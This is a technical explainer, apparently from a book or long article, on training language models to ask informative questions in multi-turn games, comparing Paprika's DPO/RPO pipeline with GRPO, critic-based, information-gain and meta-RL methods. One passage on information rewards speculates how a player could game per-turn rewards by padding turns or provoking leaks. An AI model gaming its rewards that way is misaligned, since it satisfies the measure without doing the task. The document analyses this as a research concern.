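Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the messages it wrote in winning games. The loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t |a_t^w|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t^w \mid h_{:t}^w\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it. The superscript $w$ marks a winning trajectory, $a_t^w$ is the message the player wrote on turn $t$, and $|a_t^w|$ is its length in tokens. The history $h_{:t}^w$ is everything in the conversation before that message, including the environment's latest reply. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights $\theta$, so $\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_{:t}^w)$ is the probability it assigns to that message given that history.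 Dividing by the total number of tokens keeps a long game from counting more than a short one. Tajwar and colleagues print this formula and the next one without the minus sign, but the sign is needed because minimizing the loss should make the winning messages more likely.

Masking excludes the environment's replies from the loss, so only the tokens the player wrote count. The model still reads the replies as part of the history, but it isn't trained to produce them. Without masking, some of the training on customer service games would go toward writing the customer's lines, such as reports that the refrigerator is still beeping, which the player doesn't need to do.

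### Comparing two games

Supervised fine-tuning uses nothing from the lost games. The second stage does, through *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Its original form compares two answers to the same prompt, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave a version for several turns in *From r to Q\**. In this *trajectory-level DPO*, each trajectory gets a score:

$$s(h) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{:t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_{:t})}$$

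The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an unchanging copy of the initial model. Each term, a *log-ratio*, is positive if the model being trained is more likely than the reference to write that message, and negative if it is less likely. The number $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores. The loss compares the winner $h^w$ with the loser $h^l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(s(h^w) - s(h^l)\right)\right]$$

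where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference in scores, or *margin*, into a number between 0 and 1. This follows the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for contests in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths.

Take $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, and suppose that the winner's log-ratios add up to +4 and the loser's to −3. The model is then about 55 times as likely as the reference to write the winner's messages, given the replies it received, and about a twentieth as likely to write the loser's. The margin is

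$$0.1 \times (4 - (-3)) = 0.7$$

Since $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67, the loss is $-\log 0.67$, or about 0.40. A model identical to the reference would have log-ratios of 0 and a loss of about 0.69. The lower loss here shows that this model has learned to favour the winner.

Masking the environment's replies is also mathematically justified in this formula. The probability that the environment gives a particular reply does not depend on the player's weights, so it is the same for the trained model and the reference. The ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0. If Tajwar and colleagues had instead counted the probabilities that the player assigns to the replies, training could have lowered the loss by making the model better at predicting a "yes" in the winning game, without improving its questions.

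DPO is also practical because the model doesn't have to play new games while it learns, so the games can run on one set of machines and the updates on another. Tajwar and colleagues chose it to save computation, though they expected online reinforcement learning, in which the current model keeps generating new episodes, to do better.

### Keeping the winner likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can fall while the winner becomes less likely. If the winner's log-ratios add up to −2 and the loser's to −9, the margin is again 0.7 and the loss again 0.40, but the model is only about a seventh as likely as the reference to play the winning game. The lost probability has moved to other games, which may be worse than either. Researchers call this *unintentional unalignment*. Tajwar and colleagues saw more of it when they made several pairs from the same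 task, so they used only one pair per task.

As a further safeguard, they added the supervised loss to the DPO loss, a combination that Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (RPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 1 in Paprika. Suppose the winner has 60 player tokens and the reference gives them a total log-probability of −30. If the log-ratios add up to +4, the total is −26 and the supervised loss is 26/60, or 0.43. If they add up to −2, the total is −32 and the loss is 32/60, or 0.53. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, but the RPO loss is 0.84 in the first and 0.94 in the second, so training favors the model that is more likely to play the winning game.

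The second stage, RPO, changes the model's weights in smaller steps than the first, supervised fine-tuning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was one millionth for supervised fine-tuning and a fifth of that for RPO, according to the released model's card on Hugging Face, *paprika Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*. Both stages updated the weights after every 32 examples, so one pass through all the RPO pairs takes about 165 updates.

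### One label for a whole game

A preference pair records which game was better but not which questions made it better. A player might ask whether the thing grows on trees, which is a good question, but then fail to find "apple" because it spends its last eight turns on citrus fruits. DPO penalizes every message in the lost game equally, so the good question becomes less likely along with the bad ones. Likewise, a pointless question becomes more likely if the player went on to win quickly.

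In the example with a margin of 0.7, training pushes the log-probability of every message up in the winning game and down in the losing one, with a force of $\beta(1-\sigma(0.7))$, or about 0.033. The only exceptions are the messages the two games share before they diverge. If both begin by asking whether the thing is an animal, that question adds the same log-ratio to each score and cancels out.

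Over thousands of pairs, some of these errors should average out. Good questions should turn up more often in fast wins than in failures, so training should favour them overall. But picking the fastest of 20 games also selects for luck. Suppose a player opens every game by naming one of 64 equally likely answers at random. It has a 27% chance of being right at least once in 20 games on the same task. A one-turn win is the fastest possible, so DPO would then train the model to prefer a blind guess on that task. Wrong guesses in losing games would discourage guessing, but the two effects might not balance.

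In Minesweeper, luck can also come from the board. The program places the mines only after the player's first move, so two games on the same task can have different boards, and the winner may have had an easier one. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs are not strictly valid for DPO. They saw no significant effect on performance, but they suggest KTO as an alternative because it learns from good and bad games without pairing them.

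Other methods try to identify more precisely which actions helped. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also starts from judgements of whole conversations, but its algorithms estimate the long-term consequences of each action. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists a variant for social agents that compares segments of a dialogue. Comparing segments could avoid penalising a good opening because the dialogue ended badly, provided someone can tell which segment went wrong.

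### Games of unequal length

The winner is the fastest win, so the loser is usually longer, except in games where a mistake, such as opening a mine or accusing the wrong suspect, ends play early. Length matters because a DPO score is a sum over all the player's tokens. If the winner has 100 tokens and the loser 400, and training raises the log-probability of each winning token by 0.01 and lowers that of each losing token by 0.01, the winner's sum rises by 1 and the loser's falls by 4, so the loser accounts for four-fifths of the change in the margin. Training can therefore widen the margin mostly by making long games less likely, with less effect on how the model plays a good game. RPO's supervised term partly offsets this because it uses only the winner and is divided by the winner's length.

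*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this imbalance by adding length normalization to the Bradley-Terry comparison. The simplest form of normalization divides each sum by its number of tokens, which would make both games in the example above contribute equally. Paprika would still favor fast wins with this change, because speed would still decide which game is the winner.

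Shi and colleagues also identify a problem in the theory. DPO starts from a formula for the ideal policy, the one that earns the most reward while staying close to the reference. For a single answer $x$ to a prompt, that policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $Z$, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers to the same prompt have the same $Z$, so it disappears when DPO subtracts one score from the other. In a conversation, the player chooses one message at a time, and each point in the game has its own $Z$. Two games on the same task soon reach different points, where these values differ.

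They would still cancel overall if the player could predict every reply, but a player looking for a hidden answer can't. Luck doesn't cancel, meaning how much better or worse the replies turned out than the player could have expected. If a player names the right city on its first guess, it gets a high reward, and trajectory-level DPO attributes all of that reward to the guess and none to luck. So in games with a hidden answer, the method only approximates the theory behind it.

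To solve this, Shi and colleagues propose DMPO, which limits how far the model may depart from the reference in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. Ordinary DPO instead limits departures in the model's choice of message at each point. DMPO's limit makes the partition function the same everywhere. They report better results than existing methods on three sets of multi-turn agent tasks. Paprika uses the plain sum, so we can't tell from its results how much either change would help on these games.

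### Results on familiar families

Tajwar and colleagues tested the trained model on *held-out tasks*, new tasks from the families it had practised. It played four games per task, at a more usual temperature of 0.7. Averaged over all ten families, its success rate rose by 47% relative to its original value. A model that had won 40% of its games, for example, would now win about 59%.

The success rate rose in every family. The improvement also mostly held up when twenty questions and guess my city used the older secrets from LMRL-Gym. The model therefore did more than memorise answers, though these tests can't show whether its habits carry over to other games.

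To test whether the second stage was necessary, Tajwar and colleagues compared the final model with the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. The final model won more often in all four families they tested. They attribute the improvement to the losing games, which is plausible because only the second stage uses them. But the supervised part of the RPO loss also gave the model more training on the fastest wins during that stage. A fairer comparison would have given the fine-tuned model the same extra training without the losing games.

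To test whether training on any long conversations would be enough, Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100,000 conversations between people and GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection. The model became worse at all the games. They suggest that ordinary chat rewards coherence over information-gathering, but also that the model may have *collapsed*, meaning that training damaged its general ability to write sensible replies. If so, the test is weak evidence about whether ordinary conversation can teach inquiry. It still shows that adding just any multi-turn text is not enough.

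The method is cheap for language model training. Tajwar and colleagues estimate that generating the data and running all the evaluations once costs at most $1,000 in GPT-4o-mini fees, although the whole project cost about $20,000. The training ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

### The model must already win sometimes

Paprika can only reinforce good play that the model produces by itself. If a model has a 0.1% chance of winning each game, 20 attempts at every task will yield a win on only about 2% of the tasks and nothing to learn from on the rest. Even Llama never won more than half of its training tasks in Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship and Minesweeper. More attempts help, as in Mastermind, but the computation needed rises quickly.

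A different starting model could therefore gain much less or much more. Before any training, the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B did worse than Llama on the three families where all three models were compared. Tajwar and colleagues expected the gains from Paprika to depend on how good and how varied a model's initial play is, but they didn't have the computing resources to train Qwen or Mistral. They also tried small models that DeepSeek had trained to write out long reasoning, but these would have produced no wins because they hadn't given a final answer even after 10,000 tokens.

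## Does live reinforcement learning work better, and how is credit shared among turns?

Paprika's model learned from a fixed collection of games, all played by the model before this training. Tajwar and colleagues expected better results from online reinforcement learning, in which the model plays new games throughout training. This is reasonable because a fixed collection goes out of date as the model improves. Once the model has stopped making the mistakes in the old games, it has little left to learn from them, and they contain no examples of the mistakes it makes now.

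Later studies give the expectation some support, though mostly from other games and from comparisons with other offline methods. They also found that live training can break down, with the model repeating itself and then losing games it used to win.

### One update, step by step

The commonest online method for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The current model plays the same task several times. The trainer then compares each episode's reward $R_i$ with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which gives the episode's *advantage*:

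$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

The update changes the weights so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid h_{:t}^i)$$

where $a_t^i$ is the player's message on turn $t$ of episode $i$, and $h_{:t}^i$ is the conversation before it. Messages from an episode with a positive advantage become more likely, and messages from one with a negative advantage become less likely. As in trajectory-level DPO, only the player's own tokens count. Practical versions also *clip* the update, so that it stops pushing a token whose probability has already moved a set distance. The updated model then plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

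Suppose the model plays "apple" four times and wins once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The win has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each loss has an advantage of −0.58. If the model opens all four games by asking whether it is an animal, the four pushes on that question cancel out. If the model then asks "Does it grow on trees?" in the win and one loss, the net push on that question is 1.73 − 0.58, or 1.15. But if it asks that question only in one loss, the push is −0.58, however good the question was.

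If the model loses all four games or wins all four, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a game the model wins with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ episodes end the same way is $p^N + (1-p)^N$. With eight episodes, this chance is under 1% if the model wins half the time, but 96% if it wins about one game in 200, as Llama did in Mastermind. Live training therefore still needs a model that already wins sometimes, as Paprika does, which is one reason to choose practice tasks with mixed outcomes.

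### When every turn gets the same credit

In GRPO, all the turns of an episode share one advantage. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, compared it with methods that can treat turns differently. GEM is an open-source collection of environments and training scripts, with language games adapted from TextArena. One of the alternatives, REINFORCE, weights each message by its *return*, the reward from that turn onwards:

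$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward on turn $k$, $T$ is the last turn, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A variant, REINFORCE with return batch normalization, subtracts the batch's average return from each turn's return, then divides by the standard deviation of the returns in the batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward to expect from each position.

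Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models in eight environments. GRPO did reasonably well on three single-turn puzzles but fell behind in guess-the-number and Sudoku, which give rewards during play. Plain REINFORCE was strong in most environments but settled on weaker play in Sudoku. PPO earned the highest reward on a long Sudoku task but did poorly in Minesweeper, where its critic had probably not learned accurate estimates. The normalized variant of REINFORCE did about as well as the others or better in every environment, and it doesn't need a critic.

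These results are less informative about Paprika's games, which reward only the final result. Without discounting, this makes $G_t$ the same on every turn, so REINFORCE also gives equal credit to every question.

Discounting changes this by making a quick win worth more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the fifth turn is worth 0.66 at the first turn, and a reward on the tenth is worth 0.39. Liu and colleagues tested the effect with a game in which the model guesses a hidden number from 1 to 50 and the environment replies that the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the range each time. With lower discount factors, the model used fewer turns, approaching what they give as the optimum, $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6. A perfect binary search averages slightly fewer, about 4.9, because a guess sometimes hits the number before only one candidate is left.

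Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO can't provide an incentive to finish in fewer turns because it treats the whole conversation as one action. This does rule out discounting across turns, but a trainer can get a similar effect by subtracting a little from the final reward for each turn used. Paprika creates a comparable incentive by using the fastest win as the preferred example in each preference pair.

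GEM also reports results on tools, which give a model another way to find information. Access to a Python interpreter barely helped an untrained Qwen3-4B on five mathematics benchmarks, raising its average from 35.3% to 36.2%. After reinforcement learning, it scored 49.8% with the interpreter and 41.4% without. The model evidently needed practice to make much use of the tool. On seven sets of factual questions, training raised the average from 10.2% to 22.7% without a search engine, and a model trained with one reached 43.7%. Liu and colleagues didn't report the untrained model's score with search, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search engine and how much from training.

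### Estimating what each turn is worth

A critic can help even when the only reward comes at the end, because it can estimate whether a question improved the player's prospects. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for conversations in *ArCHer*, before Paprika and with much smaller models. Their critic estimates two quantities. $V(h)$ is the reward the player can expect from the current position, and $Q(h,a)$ is what it can expect after sending message $a$. The advantage of the message is the difference:

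$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

In their version of twenty questions, the player loses 1 point each turn until it names the secret. Suppose the player expects to lose 9 more points, so $V$ is −9. If the critic estimates $Q$ at −7 for asking whether the thing grows on trees, the question's advantage, $Q - V$, is +2. Training then makes the question more likely, even if the player wastes its later turns and loses. $Q$ also averages over the possible replies, so unlike in trajectory-level DPO, a question gets no extra credit for a lucky answer.

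The critic learns these estimates by making neighbouring turns agree. The value of a message should equal the immediate reward plus the value of the position that follows the reply:

$$Q(h_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1})$$

Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The right values are easy to learn near the end of a game, and repeated updates carry them back to earlier turns. The critic can learn from old games as well as new ones, because changes in the player don't affect how the environment replies to a given message.

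ArCHer applies the critic to whole messages but trains the player token by token, giving each message's advantage as a reward at the end of the message. Earlier methods estimated a value for every token, so they had to propagate the result of a game back through hundreds of steps. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the error of a token-level critic is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times that of a message-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum length of a message in tokens. With $L = 64$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the error is 7.6 times as large.

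The ArCHer paper tests its method with GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters, on twenty questions with 157 possible secrets, guess my city with 100 cities, and other tasks. In twenty questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to score slightly above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. This comparison is the basis for the paper's claim that ArCHer is a hundred times more efficient. But −17 is a weak score when the worst possible is −20, so the comparison measures how quickly the model began to improve rather than how quickly it became good. The lists of secrets were also short and fixed, so a model could raise its score by learning them.

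A more useful comparison for Paprika is a method that repeatedly imitated the best 10% of its recent games, much like Paprika's first stage but with fresh data. The method improved quickly but levelled off below ArCHer on the harder tasks, so fresh data alone did not make imitation competitive there.

Zhou and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of recorded games. A form of ArCHer adapted to such data averaged −14.1 points in twenty questions, compared with −15.4 for imitating the best games and −16.8 for imitating them all. Another version, which used the ordinary policy-gradient update, scored −20. A critic trained only on recorded games can greatly overrate messages that don't appear in them, and the player then learns to send those messages. Live play corrects this, because the player tries the messages and the critic is trained on the results. This is a stronger reason to play new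 games than staleness alone, but it applies only to methods with a critic, which Paprika's lacks.

### Comparing moves from the same position

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found a way to compare individual turns without a critic. Their method, GiGPO, starts with a group of episodes on one task, as GRPO does. It then looks for states that occur more than once, such as the same page of a shopping site, and compares the actions the model took there:

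$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R \text{ from the same state})}{F}$$

$R_t$ is the discounted return from that action, and $F$ is either the standard deviation or 1. The method adds this step advantage to the episode's usual GRPO advantage.

Suppose the agent is on a page of search results, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 1. In one episode it clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. The first click has a return of $0.9^3$, or 0.73, and the second has a return of 0.9. In another episode the agent moves to the next page and never finds the item, so that action has a return of 0. The average of the three returns is 0.54, so the advantages are +0.36 for clicking the right item, +0.19 for clicking the wrong one and −0.54 for moving to the next page. The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Its advantage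 would fall if there were more episodes in which that click led to failure.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the success rates with $F = 1$, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Test | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
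| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

Removing either the step advantage or the episode advantage lowered performance considerably. The extra calculations added about half a second to a round of training that otherwise took 363 seconds. Dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to groups with nearly uniform results, tended to hurt performance on the harder tasks. For example, the only win in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each win in an evenly split group.

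GiGPO depends on states that recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, partly because agents return to the same rooms. GiGPO is less suited to guessing games. All episodes share the opening position, but comparing first questions adds little to what GRPO already does. After that, the state is the conversation so far, so two players who ask the same thing in different words are in different states. If no states match, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

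Looser matching causes another problem, which is that it can treat different positions as the same. If the trainer matched only the latest reply, almost every position in twenty questions would fall into one of two groups, yes or no. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) makes the more general objection that repeated states can conceal different amounts of progress. *STAPO* (2026) matches free-text observations by similarity, which would help with differences in wording but not with this problem. In Mastermind, a program could match positions by the codes still possible and the number of turns left, which together contain everything that matters about the earlier guesses, but a conversation about a broken refrigerator has no such summary.

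### Rewarding information

In a guessing game, the trainers know the secret, so after each reply they can measure the probability the model gives to it. Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) bases rewards on this probability. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, IGPO rewards each turn before the last with the change in this probability, and rewards the last turn for the final result.

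*CIGPO* (2026) introduced a version for agents that read several pieces of evidence before answering a question:

$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_{\le t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is the true answer, $q$ the question and $e_{\le t}$ the evidence up to turn $t$. The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, so the same evidence gets the same reward throughout training.

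The logarithm gives equally good questions equal rewards. With 64 equally likely answers, six questions that each halve the possibilities raise the probability of the true answer from 1/64 to 1/32, then to 1/16 and eventually to 1. With base-2 logarithms, each question earns 1 bit. If the reward were the plain difference in probability, the first question would earn 0.016 and the sixth 0.5.

If a model's beliefs are accurate, the average logarithmic reward for a question equals the question's expected information gain, which is low when the question guesses one particular answer. But training uses the reward from each actual reply, not the average, so a lucky guess can still earn 6 bits, while a question that splits the possibilities exactly in half earns 1 bit.

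These rewards suit twenty questions better than customer service, where the right answer can take many forms. "Close the door properly" and "check that the door is shut" are the same remedy, but a model may give them very different probabilities. *InfoPO* (2026) avoids the need for a known answer by measuring whether a reply affected what the player did next. It calculates how likely the player was to write its next message given the reply, then repeats the calculation with the reply hidden:

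$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{|a_{t+1}|}\Big[\log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid \text{reply shown}) - \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid \text{reply hidden})\Big]$$

If the player asks a question, the customer replies that the door doesn't close, and the player then suggests adjusting the hinge, the question earns a high reward because the suggestion would be much less likely if the reply were hidden. *InfoPO* combines this reward with the one for the final result and adjusts the balance according to how much the final rewards in a group differ, so the model can still learn something from a group of equal failures.

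Information gain can also guide which games the model plays. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) builds episodes as a branching tree and uses the information gained so far to decide which unfinished episodes to extend, so that computation goes to promising lines of inquiry.

A player may learn to collect per-turn rewards in ways the trainers didn't intend. The logarithmic reward partly protects against padding because the gains over a game add up to the final log-probability of the answer minus the initial one, so a useless question adds nothing to the total. *InfoPO*'s reward has no such limit. It tends to be positive on every turn because the player wrote its next message after reading the reply, so a longer conversation can earn more unless the reward for the final result offsets this. A player could also earn reward by asking the customer which part to discuss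 next, since the reply would strongly affect its next message without revealing anything about the fault.

Leaks are a risk for both kinds of reward. If the environment reveals the answer, as GPT-4o-mini did with Camagüey, a reward based on belief would give the turn that provoked the leak more credit than any legitimate question in the game. These weaknesses are inferred from how the rewards work, not from observed cheating.

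### When the player starts repeating itself

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied breakdowns in live training. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a two-armed bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a slippery grid. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. Each round ran sixteen episodes from each of eight starting positions.

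On the bandit and Sokoban, scores rose at first and then collapsed under both GRPO and PPO. Early in training, the model's reasoning about the bandit covered various meanings of the arms' names and the rewards they might bring, but later it repeated nearly the same text every time. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. The model learns from its own output, so wording that happened to accompany a few wins becomes more common in the next round, and other approaches disappear. In WebShop, where the model started with a high score, scores kept rising under both methods.

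Some warning signs came before the collapse. In PPO training on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups fell sharply at around step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. This fits how the group update works. As the episodes in a group become more alike, their rewards do too, so the model learns less from comparing them. Sudden large jumps in update size usually came at the point where the model no longer recovered.

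Wang and colleagues' main remedy was to train only on the starting positions with the most varied rewards. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it during the experiment. Filtering helped GRPO less. Their final method keeps only the top 25%, adds a critic and loosens some of the limits on each update. This method delayed collapse and raised final success rates, though the small model solved only about a fifth of its Sokoban puzzles in one later test.

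Written reasoning also shrank over 200 training steps, from an average of 66 tokens to 18 on the bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. On a bandit whose arm names suggested the opposite of their actual rewards, a model trained to write out its reasoning succeeded 67.6% of the time, against 56.3% for one trained without it. In Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols, the model that reasoned succeeded 18.8% of the time, against 26.2% for the one that didn't. A reward for the final result doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and some episodes earned high rewards despite incoherent reasoning. This is a concern for information-seeking, where a player needs to keep track of what each reply has ruled out.

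One experiment in *RAGEN* is closely relevant to Tajwar and colleagues' expectation. Wang and colleagues used each batch of games for one, five or ten updates before collecting new ones. The model that got new games for every update improved faster and did better on other tasks. Even ten updates per batch is far fewer than in Paprika, whose second stage makes about 165 updates from games played by the starting model.

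ArCHer's results seem to point the other way, since training was unstable when it kept only the 48 most recent games and steadier when it kept more. The difference is probably that ArCHer uses old games to train the critic, which needs many examples of what follows a message, while the player learns from messages it has just written. In *RAGEN*, the games train the player directly, so old games correct the behavior of an earlier version of the player.

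These results make it likely that Paprika would gain from playing new games between updates. But none of them compares live training with trajectory-level DPO on the same games, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A fixed collection also has the advantage that the model's new output never becomes training data, so it can't start the cycle of repetition that Wang and colleagues saw.

### Spending an early attempt on exploration

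In all these methods, exploration has to pay for itself before the episode ends. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, extended the horizon to several attempts at the same task. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three linked episodes from the same starting position. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it can read the reflection and the earlier episode during the next attempt. An action in episode $n$ then gets credit for later successes as well:

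$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary return within the episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of a later episode from its start, and $N$ is the number of episodes. The discount between episodes, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, was 0.6 in the main experiments. If the first attempt fails and the second earns 1, every action in the first attempt gets 0.6. If only the third attempt succeeds, those actions get 0.36. A move that loses the first game can therefore earn credit if it reveals something that helps win the next one. The reflection also gets credit for the following episode, so the model learns to write useful reflections.

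This is similar to the robot cook that looks around an unfamiliar kitchen before starting work. Jiang and colleagues contrast it with Paprika, which they say relies on recorded data and therefore learns by imitation rather than active exploration. That is a little unfair, since Paprika's second stage also learns from lost games and its player explores within each game, though Paprika never rewards a player for losing a game in a useful way.

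Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer, using GiGPO for the updates, and compared this with ordinary GiGPO training. Both methods used 24 episodes per task in each update. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

| Game | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | Linked episodes | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
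| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | Linked episodes | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | Linked episodes | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, the model trained on linked episodes did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third, as one would expect if it uses the first attempt to learn about the task. Its play was also more varied than the ordinarily trained model's. But training on linked episodes also gave a gain of almost 12 percentage points in Sokoban, which has no hidden information, so some of the improvement must come from correcting bad plans rather than finding hidden facts.

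The model's reflections were more useful than the records of earlier games that they summarized. In Minesweeper, the model solved 80.5% of boards within three attempts when it could read only its reflections, 69.5% when it could read only the records, and 74.4% when it could read both. The best discount factor varied by game. The model did better at Minesweeper with 0.9 than with 0.6, which suggests that early exploration is worth more in that game. The main drawback is that training took about twice as long, because linked episodes have to run one after another.

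Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld and tested on two others. On tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it away, the success rate was 81.0% with linked episodes, 58.1% with ordinary training and 42.8% with prompting alone. On tasks with two objects to put away, the rates were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. The new chores closely resembled the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it away. On harder versions of familiar games, linked episodes still led by about 10 points in Sokoban with the most boxes and 5 in Minesweeper with the most mines.

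Song and colleagues found a similar split between first and later attempts when a model receives a written critique of its answer and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second but barely improved the first. They got better first answers by also training the model to produce its corrected answer directly from the original prompt. This method works for a puzzle with a fixed solution, but in a guessing game it would train the player to name a secret it can't yet know.

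The value of linked training therefore depends on whether the task allows another try. A programming agent can often rerun a failed test, and a shopper can return to the search page. But a support agent often can't undo a wrong remedy, so it needs to get the first attempt right.

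## Which games should the model practise next?

Some of Paprika's games yielded far more training data than others. The model played about 24 games of twenty questions for each preference pair used in training, but about 257 games of Mastermind. Since playing is the main use of compute, someone training a model with a fixed amount of compute would want to use it on the tasks the model will learn most from.

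A model learns nothing from a game task if every attempt ends the same way, whether it is trained with preference pairs or GRPO. This is true even if the model wins in five turns every time, because no attempt is better than another. In ordinary language model training, by contrast, almost any text is useful, because the model can nearly always get a little better at predicting the next word.

A *curriculum* is a rule that decides which tasks the model practises next. Ideally it would identify the informative tasks before the model plays them, because playing every task to find out would use up the games it is meant to save. Tajwar and colleagues therefore sort tasks into groups and assume that tasks in the same group are about equally useful. The model's results on a few games from a group then indicate whether the group's other games are worth playing.

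### Learning potential

Their estimate of how much the model would gain from practising a task $\tau$ now, its *learning potential*, is

$$\nu_\pi(\tau) = \frac{\sigma_\pi(\tau)}{R_\pi(\tau)}$$

where $R_\pi(\tau)$ is the average reward that the current policy $\pi$ earns on the task and $\sigma_\pi(\tau)$ is the standard deviation of that reward. Statisticians call this ratio the coefficient of variation. The numerator is there because DPO learns from a better game and a worse one, and it works poorly when the two are too similar. The denominator corrects for scale. A game scored out of 100 has a larger standard deviation than one scored out of 1 simply because of its units.

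The experiment used the number of turns in place of the reward and counted a failed game as 20 turns, the limit. Suppose the model plays four games with the same secret, finding it in 6, 8 and 14 turns and failing once. The average is 12 turns and the standard deviation is 5.5, so the learning potential is about 0.46. A secret that takes 5, 5, 6 and 6 turns scores about 0.09, and one that the model never finds scores 0. The first secret looks the most useful because the model sometimes finds it quickly and sometimes not at all, so its own games contain both good and bad play.

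Tajwar and colleagues actually use the sample standard deviation and multiply the ratio by $1 + 1/(4n)$, a correction for small samples of $n$ games. These two adjustments raise the first two scores to 0.56 and 0.11. With the 20 games they played per task, the adjustments add only about 4%.

### Choosing a group

Picking a group is itself a bandit problem, in which each group is a lever and the payout is the learning potential of a task drawn from it. Tajwar and colleagues use the upper confidence bound rule from the bandit studies, with its bonus for rarely tried levers. Each group $k$ gets the score

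$$\theta_k = \frac{s_k}{n_k} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \sum_j n_j}{n_k}}$$

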